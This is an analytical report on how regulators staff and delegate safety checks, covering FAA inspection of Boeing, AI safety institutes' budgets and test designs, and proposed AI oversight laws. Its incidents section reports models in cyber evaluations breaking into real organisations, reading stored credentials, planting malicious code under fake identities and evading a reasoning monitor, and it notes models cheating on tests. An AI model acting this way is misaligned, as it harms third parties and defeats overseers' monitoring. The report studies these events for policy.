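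The rising count was a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the airplanes were getting worse. FAA inspectors had only recently taken over this work and may have become better at it. To tell these explanations apart, the FAA needed to compare two groups of inspectors on similar airplanes over the same period.

The FAA came close to this in September 2025, when it and Boeing began issuing airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. In FAA (2026), the announcement that ended the arrangement, the agency reported "comparable production quality findings" from Boeing's weeks and its own over eight months. Boeing resumed issuing the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 airplanes on 20 July 2026.

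Having the two groups of inspectors alternate weeks is a better design than comparing one year with the next, because both groups would see the effect if Boeing's production improved over the winter or a supplier sent bad parts in the spring. A large difference in their findings would then suggest that one group was overlooking or hiding problems. Comparable findings are some evidence that Boeing's unit members reported about as much as government inspectors would have, which the break-even model of delegation depends on. They are also evidence against gross under-reporting of the kind researchers found in Gujarat.

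The strength of this evidence depends on how many airplanes each side certified and how many issues it found, and the FAA's announcement didn't include those numbers. If each side certified 150 airplanes and found an average of five issues on each, and the counts varied only by chance, the comparison would usually detect a true difference of 15 percent. Counts on real airplanes probably vary more, so the difference would have to be larger to be detected.

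Serious faults are much harder to compare because they are rare. If one airplane in 100 had a serious fault, each side would see only one or two such airplanes. Boeing's inspectors could miss all of these faults without noticeably changing the total number of findings.

Both groups could also miss the same faults. Neither a government inspector nor a Boeing inspector would have seen the missing bolts behind the finished wall, so their findings would have been comparable. The design measures the difference between the two groups' miss rates, but not the rates themselves. To estimate those, the FAA would need both groups to inspect the same airplanes for a capture-recapture comparison.

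Because the weeks were fixed, a Boeing manager could also have influenced the result by delaying a troublesome airplane until the company's own inspectors were on duty, or by fixing it more carefully before the FAA's week. Nothing in the announcement suggests that this happened, but choosing between FAA and Boeing inspectors at random shortly before each inspection would have made it much harder. The first stage also covered only some airplanes, which may have been the easier ones.

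Unit members may behave differently now that the comparison has ended. During the trial, Boeing wanted to regain its authority and knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so managers had a strong reason not to interfere with their inspectors. Because that reason is weaker now, eight months of good results are limited evidence about the following years.

The comparison also leaves out the main expected benefit of delegation, that it gives FAA inspectors more time to watch assembly. The door-plug case supports watching assembly, because the missing bolts were visible on the factory floor but hidden at the final inspection. But the agency could lose much of this benefit if its inspectors watched only weekday first shifts and familiar processes.

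The FAA could keep testing Boeing's inspectors at modest cost by reinspecting a random 5 percent of the airplanes they certify, without telling them in advance which ones. At 40 airplanes a month, the FAA would reinspect two. This would reveal a general decline in the inspectors' work within a year or two, but it would catch few rare faults.

The same method would suit AI models better than airplanes, because a developer can give its own testers and a government team identical copies of a model to test at the same time, without seeing each other's results. Each team would learn what the other had missed on every model tested.

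## AI safety institutes: staff, test budgets and the failures they have found

The British and American AI safety institutes can test a model before release only if its developer agrees, so what they find depends on access as well as on staff and money.

### Staff and powers in Britain, the United States and the EU

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its progress report that month. It now reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The £66 million also covers policy staff, administrators and research grants, so dividing it by the number of evaluators would overstate the cost of each one.

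The institute's director, Beaumont (2025), reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Its staff worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find dozens of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse, and helped developers fix such problems. Nobody knows how many similar weaknesses the staff missed, so we can't tell from these findings whether tripling the team lowered the miss rate. Models also gained new abilities over the same period, so each evaluator had more to test.

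The American institute is much smaller. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It publishes no headcount. As a rough estimate, $10 million would pay for 40 people if each cost $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, with nothing left for computing. The center can also draw on other agencies. It leads a taskforce on national security testing that had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. (NIST, the government's standards agency, is the center's parent body.)

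The center began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and news outlets reported that month that NIST was preparing to dismiss recently hired employees, who made up much of the institute's staff. No public count shows how many employees the institute lost. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as CAISI. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

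The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has lost two directors in 2026. The government hired and fired the first within days in April. His successor resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of NIST to fill in (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In June, a House committee had approved a bill to give the center a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

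Despite losing directors, the center still had people who could run tests in July 2026, when it and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The center has since stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported, so outsiders can no longer see whether its tests have become fewer or less thorough.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement. In 2025 the Commission said its AI Office, which does this work, had more than 125 staff, but that figure includes lawyers, policy officials and administrators.

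| Body | Technical staff | Annual budget | Can it demand access to a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 | £66 million | No |
| US center (formerly CAISI) | Not published; about 40 at most, estimated from the budget | $10 million | No |
| EU AI Office | No separate figure; more than 125 staff of all kinds in 2025 | Part of the Commission's budget | Yes |

AISI's access to new models came into doubt in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the two companies might not let AISI test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, but had reversed that request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If a developer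 withholds a model, AISI cannot test it before release, however many evaluators it employs.

### The same models with a larger budget

Two AISI studies from 2026 varied the computing budget of their tests, which makes them the nearest thing to an experiment on evaluators' resources.

A test budget is usually a limit on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. When a model reaches the limit, the test ends and the evaluators record a failure. They set limits to save money and to compare models on equal terms. The limits did little harm with older models, because most got stuck early and a longer run only cost more.

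UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, examined whether this was still true. AISI and Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI, each ran some of their private hacking exercises on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far more than usual. Because the model and the task stayed the same throughout an attempt, AISI could see what it would have missed by stopping sooner.

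Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The newer models gained the most and could use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Each doubling of the budget raised the models' success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 5 million to 10 million.

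AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. If a regulator's threshold for concern were 20 percent, the model would pass the 2-million-token test.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and health care.

| Tasks | Increase in budget (tokens) | Change in measured ability |
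|---|---|---|
| AISI's short hacking exercises | 10 million to 50 million | About 8% of tasks solved only at the larger budget |
| Software engineering (TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro) | 1 million to 10 million | Performance up about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 1 million to 5 million | Performance up about 22% |
| Simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours | To at least 30 million | No model finished it with less |
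| Length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time | 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 2 hours of human work to about 14 |
| Health questions (HealthBench) | Beyond the usual budget | None; every model had leveled off |

A test with a small token budget is most likely to miss a model's ability to do long tasks, because the limit cuts those off first. These tasks include attacks with many steps, which are among the threats a safety institute most needs to know about. AISI compared 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found that the tokens a model needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and a one-hour task took millions, while week-long work can take billions.

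The miss rate can also rise when an institute keeps its token limit fixed, because newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it could complete tasks of about four hours. Testing with a small budget also makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the trend in the length of hacking tasks they could complete was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget.

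More computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and it did not improve results on the health questions. AISI also notes that METR's results on some software tasks may not follow the same pattern. The March study had enough attempts to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to measure each success rate precisely. Solving an exercise in a practice network is only partial evidence that a model could attack a defended one.

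### What the budget studies leave open about people

The larger tests were cheap. A run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost about $7,800. If each run used a billion tokens at the same price per token, all 780 runs would cost about $156,000. Both the British and American institutes could afford that for an important model.

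A shortage of money probably doesn't explain why evaluators used low token limits for so long. They had good reason to believe that longer runs were a waste, but that stopped being true when the models improved, and someone had to suspect the change and test for it. AISI's staff also had to give the models a tool for keeping track of a long run, without which the extra tokens might have achieved little. An institute with the same computing budget but fewer capable engineers could have missed the effect.

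The studies therefore show that a test with too small a budget can miss dangerous abilities, and that this error is large for hacking. They do not measure how many more faults an institute would miss with 50 evaluators instead of 100, or with novices instead of experienced staff. Measuring that would require two teams of different size or experience to test the same model.

### Where evaluators' time goes

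A badly built test gives wrong results however large its budget. In one AISI evaluation in July 2026, an error in some of the instructions led models to treat the exercise as unsolvable unless they went beyond its scope. AISI has since added checks that each task is correctly specified and has an intended solution. A hacking exercise can involve a whole simulated network, so these checks require people who know both network security and how models behave.

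After a test, someone should read the record of what the model did. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets the same score as one that does the work, and only the record shows the difference. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A score of zero can also mislead, because the model might have lacked the ability, run out of tokens or been given a broken task.

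Reading the records of a model's attempts takes much longer than scoring them. Ten attempts at each of 78 tasks produce 780 records. If each took an hour to read, a team of ten would need almost two working weeks. AISI has released software that helps evaluators follow a model's work and pick out the parts to check, and another tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. These save a lot of time, but a person still has to judge whether the software has interpreted the records correctly.

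Institutes often have little time to test a model before its release. When the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, they cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its own staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. A larger computing budget helps when time is short because tests can run in parallel, and more staff can share the work of reading the results. But ten people can't necessarily invent a good new test in a tenth of the time one person would need, so an institute has to do much of that work before the model arrives.

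Larger computing budgets give staff more to read, because longer test runs leave longer records. An institute that raised its token limit twentyfold and kept the same staff would see models succeed more often but could examine a smaller share of what they did. This matters most for faults that scores don't measure, such as a model doing something harmful while reaching the right answer.

### Models that reached real systems during tests

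Several such faults became known in 2026, when models being tested gained access to computer systems outside the test or tried to harm them.

| Who ran the tests | First known event | How it came to light | Review that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unexpected activity in May, intrusion at another company in July | OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July | Reports by OpenAI and two independent research firms in August |
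| Anthropic (three incidents) | April | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found them by 24 July | Anthropic's assessment in September; an investigation by METR |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | January | Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR | The same METR investigation |
| UK AISI | 25 July | AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July | Reviews by AISI and Anthropic in October; AISI also planned one by METR |

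OpenAI had the clearest early warnings before its models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report describes models using an internal system in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage there in early July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools. Although signs like those in May are easier to recognize in hindsight, OpenAI's staff had weeks to connect them, so the delay came at least partly from how they interpreted the evidence.

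Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had built the tests, left the connection open. The models then broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic began searching 141,006 records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, but the evidence had gone unread until the search. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

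In one of these incidents, a model published a harmful package in a public software library. The library's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only when it searched its records in July.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, models took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. AISI noticed the incident within about three days. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A project maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

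AISI's general security monitoring raised the alert when it detected an unusual kind of network traffic. The evaluation team began reading the records within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. Skilled staff clearly made the response fast. But nobody had been watching the runs as they happened, and without that traffic AISI might have taken much longer to notice.

More evaluators would not necessarily have prevented this. AISI already had more than 100 technical staff, some of whom had published a test in March of whether models can break out of a closed environment. In July the models could reach the internet without breaking out, because AISI had left the connection open. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". No one had told the models what they could not do on the internet, as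 the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in its account of AISI's technical report.

The incident also took staff time that AISI would otherwise have spent on testing. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and put several teams to work on security. The institute limited internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, about two months later. A smaller institute would have had fewer people to spare for the security work and might have had to stop for longer.

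### Why more runs of the old tests would not have helped

Anthropic had checked its models for harmful behavior before releasing them, but those checks gave no warning of faults this serious. In its September assessment, Anthropic explains that it had never tried an exercise with both mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and no permitted solution.

It then built one, in which Mythos 5, the model behind most of the actions in AISI's incident, did something severely harmful in roughly 80 percent of attempts. If the attempts were independent, a test with only three of them would miss the behavior less than 1 percent of the time. The earlier checks therefore failed because nobody had thought of the right test, not because they had too few trials.

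The test was easier to invent after the incidents, because Anthropic knew what to look for. But the result suggests that a small institute with inventive staff could sometimes find a fault that a much richer developer had missed. AISI's exercise produced the same kind of behavior, though nobody had planned for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, there is about a 10 percent chance that none of ten independent runs would show the behavior. The real runs were not fully independent, since one model left messages that later ones found and used.

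UK AISI built a repeatable test for this behavior within about two months of the accident, while several of its teams were also busy with security repairs. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### What developers find and report about themselves

The developers deserve credit for their openness. Anthropic published its first three incidents a week after it started looking, and it later disclosed the fourth. No law required it to publish so much detail, some of it embarrassing. Axios reported that Meta has also said one of its models broke into real systems during testing.

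But a company can report only what it has found, and a developer that has never searched can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents. This problem differs from the one in the simple model of delegation, where company reviewers might hide faults they had found. Anthropic did not know until late July that it had anything to report, and it began its search because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. A duty to report incidents would therefore have made no difference in April, though a duty to search the records might have.

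Anthropic used AI for the first search because reading 141,006 records at ten minutes each would take one person almost 15 years. The search was also incomplete, because it left out a set of records from other tests that turned out to have internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August, while assembling files for METR, and found the January incident in those records. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which its Claude model reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

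That is reassuring, but the people and the AI system that missed a case may both miss other kinds of cases. Anthropic tested some of its new monitoring tools on the old incidents and found that one type, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the worst case. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behavior.

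All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem with the supply of tests, and the site's earlier coverage linked one vendor to breaches at three developers. When developers share a contractor, a mistake in one test environment can affect all of them, so a clean result at a second company is weaker evidence than it appears. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet security conditions before they test unreleased models without safeguards.

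Developers also decide how to describe what they found. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September, after a more thorough analysis, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had dismissed evidence that their targets were real. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. The correction is evidence against deliberate concealment, but for about six weeks the public had only the milder account. After OpenAI published its technical report, Forlini (2026) pointed to matters that the company still had not disclosed.

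Outside reviewers can catch weak reasoning as well as missing facts. In May 2026, METR published a review of part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research (METR, 2026). METR concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had seen some of Anthropic's private material. For the 2026 incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR records and let employees speak to it in confidence for at least eight weeks.

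Of the six incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI described, government staff discovered only the one that occurred on their own machines. The FDA's record with device recalls is similar, with manufacturers identifying the problem in 96 percent of cases. Government staff probably did not find the other five incidents because an institute that receives a copy of a model does not receive the developer's records of its own tests, which held the evidence. AISI has no legal power to demand those records, and UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

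The EU can demand documents, but its staff would then have the same problem of too many to read. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than 900 years to read even the 9.2 million records that Anthropic's first scan picked out. The AI Office would need software to search them and engineers who could tell when the software had missed something.

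## Staffing and delegation choices for bodies that oversee frontier AI models

Governments are now deciding who should employ the people who check frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Current American arrangements are voluntary and leave most of the checking to developers. The main bill before Congress would require checks but give much of the work to private firms.

### What is in force and what is proposed

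In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gives the federal government up to a month before release to examine advanced models for national security risks. Developers can choose whether to take part, Newsday (2026) reported. The rules for these reviews are confidential. Advocates have asked the president to release them, and ARI (2026), an AI policy group, published their letter in September. While the rules stay secret, outsiders can't tell how many models the government reviews or how many people do the work.

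The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to four commitments without dates. They added dates in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

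In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. It covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its strictest rules apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain a private evaluator licensed by a new Commerce Department official. The bill went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

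Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October. It also requires outside evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department, not get a license. After criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

In the European Union, the AI Act lets the Commission test a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. Britain has promised more than it has enacted. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. In October 2026 the government announced plans to adjust legislation and improve incident response (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).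 AISI was still testing models by agreement that autumn, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew.

| Arrangement | Who checks the model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Federal staff, for up to a month before release | In force, voluntary |
| White House accord | Company teams and auditors the company hires | In force, voluntary |
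| FRONTIER Act | Private evaluators with a federal license | In a House committee as of September |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluators who register but need no license | Draft, under revision |
| EU AI Act | Commission staff or experts it appoints | In force |
| UK plan for AISI | AISI staff | Promised in 2024; testing still depends on developers' consent |

### A large in-house staff

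Supporters of a large government team want evaluators who have no clients to please and who can apply what they learn from one developer's model to the next. Such a team can also use classified information about threats that a private firm may not have access to. Roll Call reported that the House committee bill would give the US testing center a legal basis and authorize its funding.

Both American plans for private evaluators would need government engineers too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and that the secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Anthropic's draft sets a harder test. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly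 pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court with its own case, separate from the evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would defer to neither the department nor the evaluator. A department without its own engineers could hardly prepare such a case in the days before a release.

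A government can spend years building a team and lose it in weeks. The closest precedent is the Dallas district, where thrifts made riskier investments after most of their supervisors resigned. Losing expertise would probably be as bad at an AI institute, where only a few people may know how to run a particular kind of test.

The thrifts' riskier behavior might not carry over to AI developers, because supervisors could punish thrifts, while a developer that volunteers for testing can ignore the result. Under a voluntary arrangement, losing evaluators would mostly cause more faults to go unnoticed. If the government could suspend models, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, losing evaluators might also make developers less careful.

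### Private evaluators

Private firms can pay more than a government and hire faster. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Others in the industry object to the FRONTIER Act's audits and demands for data, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports.

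Several rules in the FRONTIER Act should make evaluators report more of what they find. An applicant for a license must show that it is independent of the AI industry and describe its methods and its staff's qualifications. The evaluator must have access to the developer's unredacted records, systems and employees. At least every six months, it must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot see the report first and ask for changes. The report must describe any limits on the evaluator's access.

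Anthropic's draft has no licensing standards. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported far more violations once the plants no longer chose and paid them, which suggests that a license alone will not make evaluators independent. Under both American proposals, the developer hires its own evaluator. Anthropic's draft forbids fees that depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act applies the same rule to a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety policies. But an evaluator on a fixed fee still wants the developer to hire it again the next year.

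The pressure could be stronger than in Gujarat because there are so few clients. An evaluator that works for three of the six companies in the accord could lose a third of its income by upsetting one of them. Legislators could reduce the pressure by having the government assign evaluators at random and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

The FRONTIER Act relies instead on the threat that a verification firm will lose its license. The government would have to revoke the license if models the firm had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the firm had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. If a license is worth $50 million to a firm and hiding a problem saves a $5 million contract, hiding it is profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 10 percent. Catastrophes are too rare to expose many hidden problems,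 so government staff would have to find the problems by repeating some of the firm's tests.

Licensing also needs technical staff. Before granting a license, officials would have to find every element of the applicant's plan adequate. Officials who don't understand the plan's methods can only check that the form is complete.

### Government inspectors inside the companies

Some regulators station staff at the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and it limits how long each one stays at one site. An inspector at an AI developer could read test records as they come in and ask engineers about odd results the same day. Government testers who receive only a copy of the model can do neither. Most of the evidence of the 2026 incidents was in the developers' records.

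Inspectors risk becoming too familiar with the people they inspect. George Ball and colleagues found that FDA inspections of device plants predicted later recalls only when the investigator was new to the plant. This could be a bigger problem for resident inspectors, who would see the same managers every day rather than once every year or two. But AI developers change their products so often that an inspector has less reason to assume last year's clean result still holds.

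Regular rotation would help. A government that placed three inspectors at each of six companies would need 18 people. If it replaced one of the three at each company every six months, each inspector would stay for 18 months, and at least one would always know the company well. Inspectors who moved between developers could compare their practices, though the companies would worry that their trade secrets might reach competitors.

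On-site inspectors can miss problems if they look only where they are used to looking, as the FAA's inspectors at the 737 factory often did. A resident AI inspector should therefore pick some test runs at random and have the right to see any record.

### Self-assessment with reports, whistleblowers and liability

The White House accord comes closest to self-assessment, although it adds an outside auditor. The argument for it is that developers have the most data and can correct a model within days, while rules written now may soon be outdated. Incident reports, whistleblowers and the threat of lawsuits are meant to keep developers honest.

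Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one had happened. Anthropic did not discover its April 2026 incident until July, so it would not have missed a deadline in the months between. It is also unclear whether that incident would qualify. The bill covers the theft of a model, catastrophic harm, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A model that breaks into a real company during a test might count as loss of control, but the bill does not define that term.

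Whistleblowers can reveal problems that their colleagues noticed but withheld. The draft Great American AI Act, a broader bill, includes protections for them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A Cruise employee with a safe way to contact NHTSA could have corrected the crash reports that omitted the dragging of a pedestrian. But no whistleblower could have reported Anthropic's April incident before July.

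The record of self-certified cars is the best guide to this design, though AI developers may be harder to oversee this way. Outsiders filmed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus, but there may be no outsiders to notice a fault in a model that a developer uses only inside the company. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The Act's official would have to review each report developers filed, so this design needs government analysts too.

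Liability is a weak backup here, because a frontier model could cause more damage than its developer could pay for.

### Pay, shares and secondments

All four designs draw on the same small group of experts. The pay scale for most white-collar federal employees stops just below $200,000 a year. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic advertised many research posts at more than $300,000, not counting shares. Raising the pay of 50 government evaluators by $200,000 each would cost $10 million, which equals the annual budget of the US testing center.

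Developers could easily afford to pay for this staffing. Suppose five of them each spend $10 billion on AI over three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules. A levy of half a percent on that spending would raise about $83 million a year, roughly as much as AISI's budget. As written, the bill allows fees only to cover the cost of keeping a register of developers. If Congress allowed broader fees, it should avoid tying them to the speed of reviews. The drug review fees of 1992 came with deadlines, and approvals then bunched just before those deadlines.

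Some people accept lower pay because they care about the work or want the experience. AISI hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Recruits from developers know how models are trained and tested, but they may own shares in a former employer or hope to return to the industry. US law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. An evaluator who still owns OpenAI shares might therefore be unable to work on OpenAI's models, and perhaps its rivals' models, which would leave few frontier models for them to evaluate.

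Staff seconded from a developer, meaning lent for a year or two, pose a greater risk than company reviewers. They expect to return to the developer, so they could have the same motive to hide faults, but they work inside government. Secondees from universities or other regulators pose less risk. If a government borrows people from industry, it could have them build tests and tools but leave judgments about particular models to permanent staff.

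The FRONTIER Act creates a similar difficulty for private evaluators. They must have technically qualified staff and be independent of the AI industry, but many of the most qualified people have worked in it. Few firms may qualify if officials read the independence rule strictly, while a looser reading may leave evaluators judging former colleagues.

### A few developers and thousands of products

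A body that oversees only frontier developers has an advantage over the FDA or NHTSA because it has far fewer products to review. If six companies each released five models a year, 100 evaluators who each worked 1,600 hours a year would have more than 5,000 hours for each AI model, compared with the 32 hours per file that reviewers had in the simple model. The body could therefore evaluate every new frontier model.

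A body that oversees frontier AI models could not also cover everything built on them. Thousands of companies put the same few models into medical software, customer service and coding tools. A model can pass every test for catastrophic risk and still give bad advice in a hospital's program because of instructions or data that another company added. The FDA and other regulators would still have to handle those faults, and they have far less time for each product.

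Regulators could also miss significant model updates. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish new risk assessments when it substantially modifies a model. The government would write the criteria for substantial modifications, but the developer would apply them through a process described in its own safety policy. Boeing had a similar role with the 737 MAX and did not identify MCAS as a significant change. Government staff would therefore need to check a sample of the changes that developers call minor.

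The bill would let officials raise its computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

### Models that change faster than staff can learn

AISI found that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Britain's AI minister gave the five-month figure to Parliament (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). A new FDA device reviewer needs two to three years of training. If task length kept doubling every five months, models could complete hacking tasks 28 times as long after two years and almost 150 times as long after three.

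An AI institute can't train people that slowly, so it has to hire evaluators who already know the technology. What they learn about each developer will remain useful for longer, but only if they stay at the institute.

Legislation has the same problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have up to 180 days to write its licensing rules. Developers could then wait up to a year after the government licensed the first suitable evaluator. If both steps took the full time, the first compulsory assessments would begin at least 18 months after the bill became law. At the same rate of doubling, models would by then complete tasks about 12 times as long as those they could complete when Congress passed the bill.

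### Sorting files by machine

Software could help a small staff pick out the files that most need attention. In *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles (2024) tested this idea on 31,904 medical devices that companies submitted for 510(k) clearance between 2008 and 2020. Companies had recalled 10.3 percent of them by the end of 2021. The researchers trained a program on 70 percent of the devices, using only information available at submission, and tested it on the rest.

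Given one device that was later recalled and one that was not, the program gave the recalled device a higher risk score 76 percent of the time. Devices scored as riskier if the older devices they relied on were new to the market or had recent recalls. The researchers then set two cutoffs. The program would recommend accepting devices with a predicted recall risk below 6 percent and rejecting those above 17.7 percent, with only a brief human check, and FDA staff would fully review the rest. The published results imply roughly these outcomes for the 9,572 test devices:

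| Recommendation | Share of submissions | Share later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Accept after a brief check | 28% | 3% |
| Full review by FDA staff | 60% | 10% |
| Reject after a brief check | 12% | 28% |

This policy would have cut the number of full reviews by 40.5 percent and stopped 32.9 percent of the devices that were later recalled. Zhalechian and colleagues estimate that it would save about $1.7 billion a year in replacement costs. But to stop 325 devices that were later recalled, it would have rejected about 830 that never were. The researchers argue that patients would lose little, because a similar device is usually on sale already. Manufacturers would lose more, and the savings estimate leaves out their costs.

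Sorting the files by risk looks more useful than the rejections. The program put 28 percent of the files in the low-risk group, and these accounted for only about 9 percent of later recalls. If the hypothetical agency that lost a fifth of its reviewers skipped a group like this, it would undo about half the damage caused by the loss.

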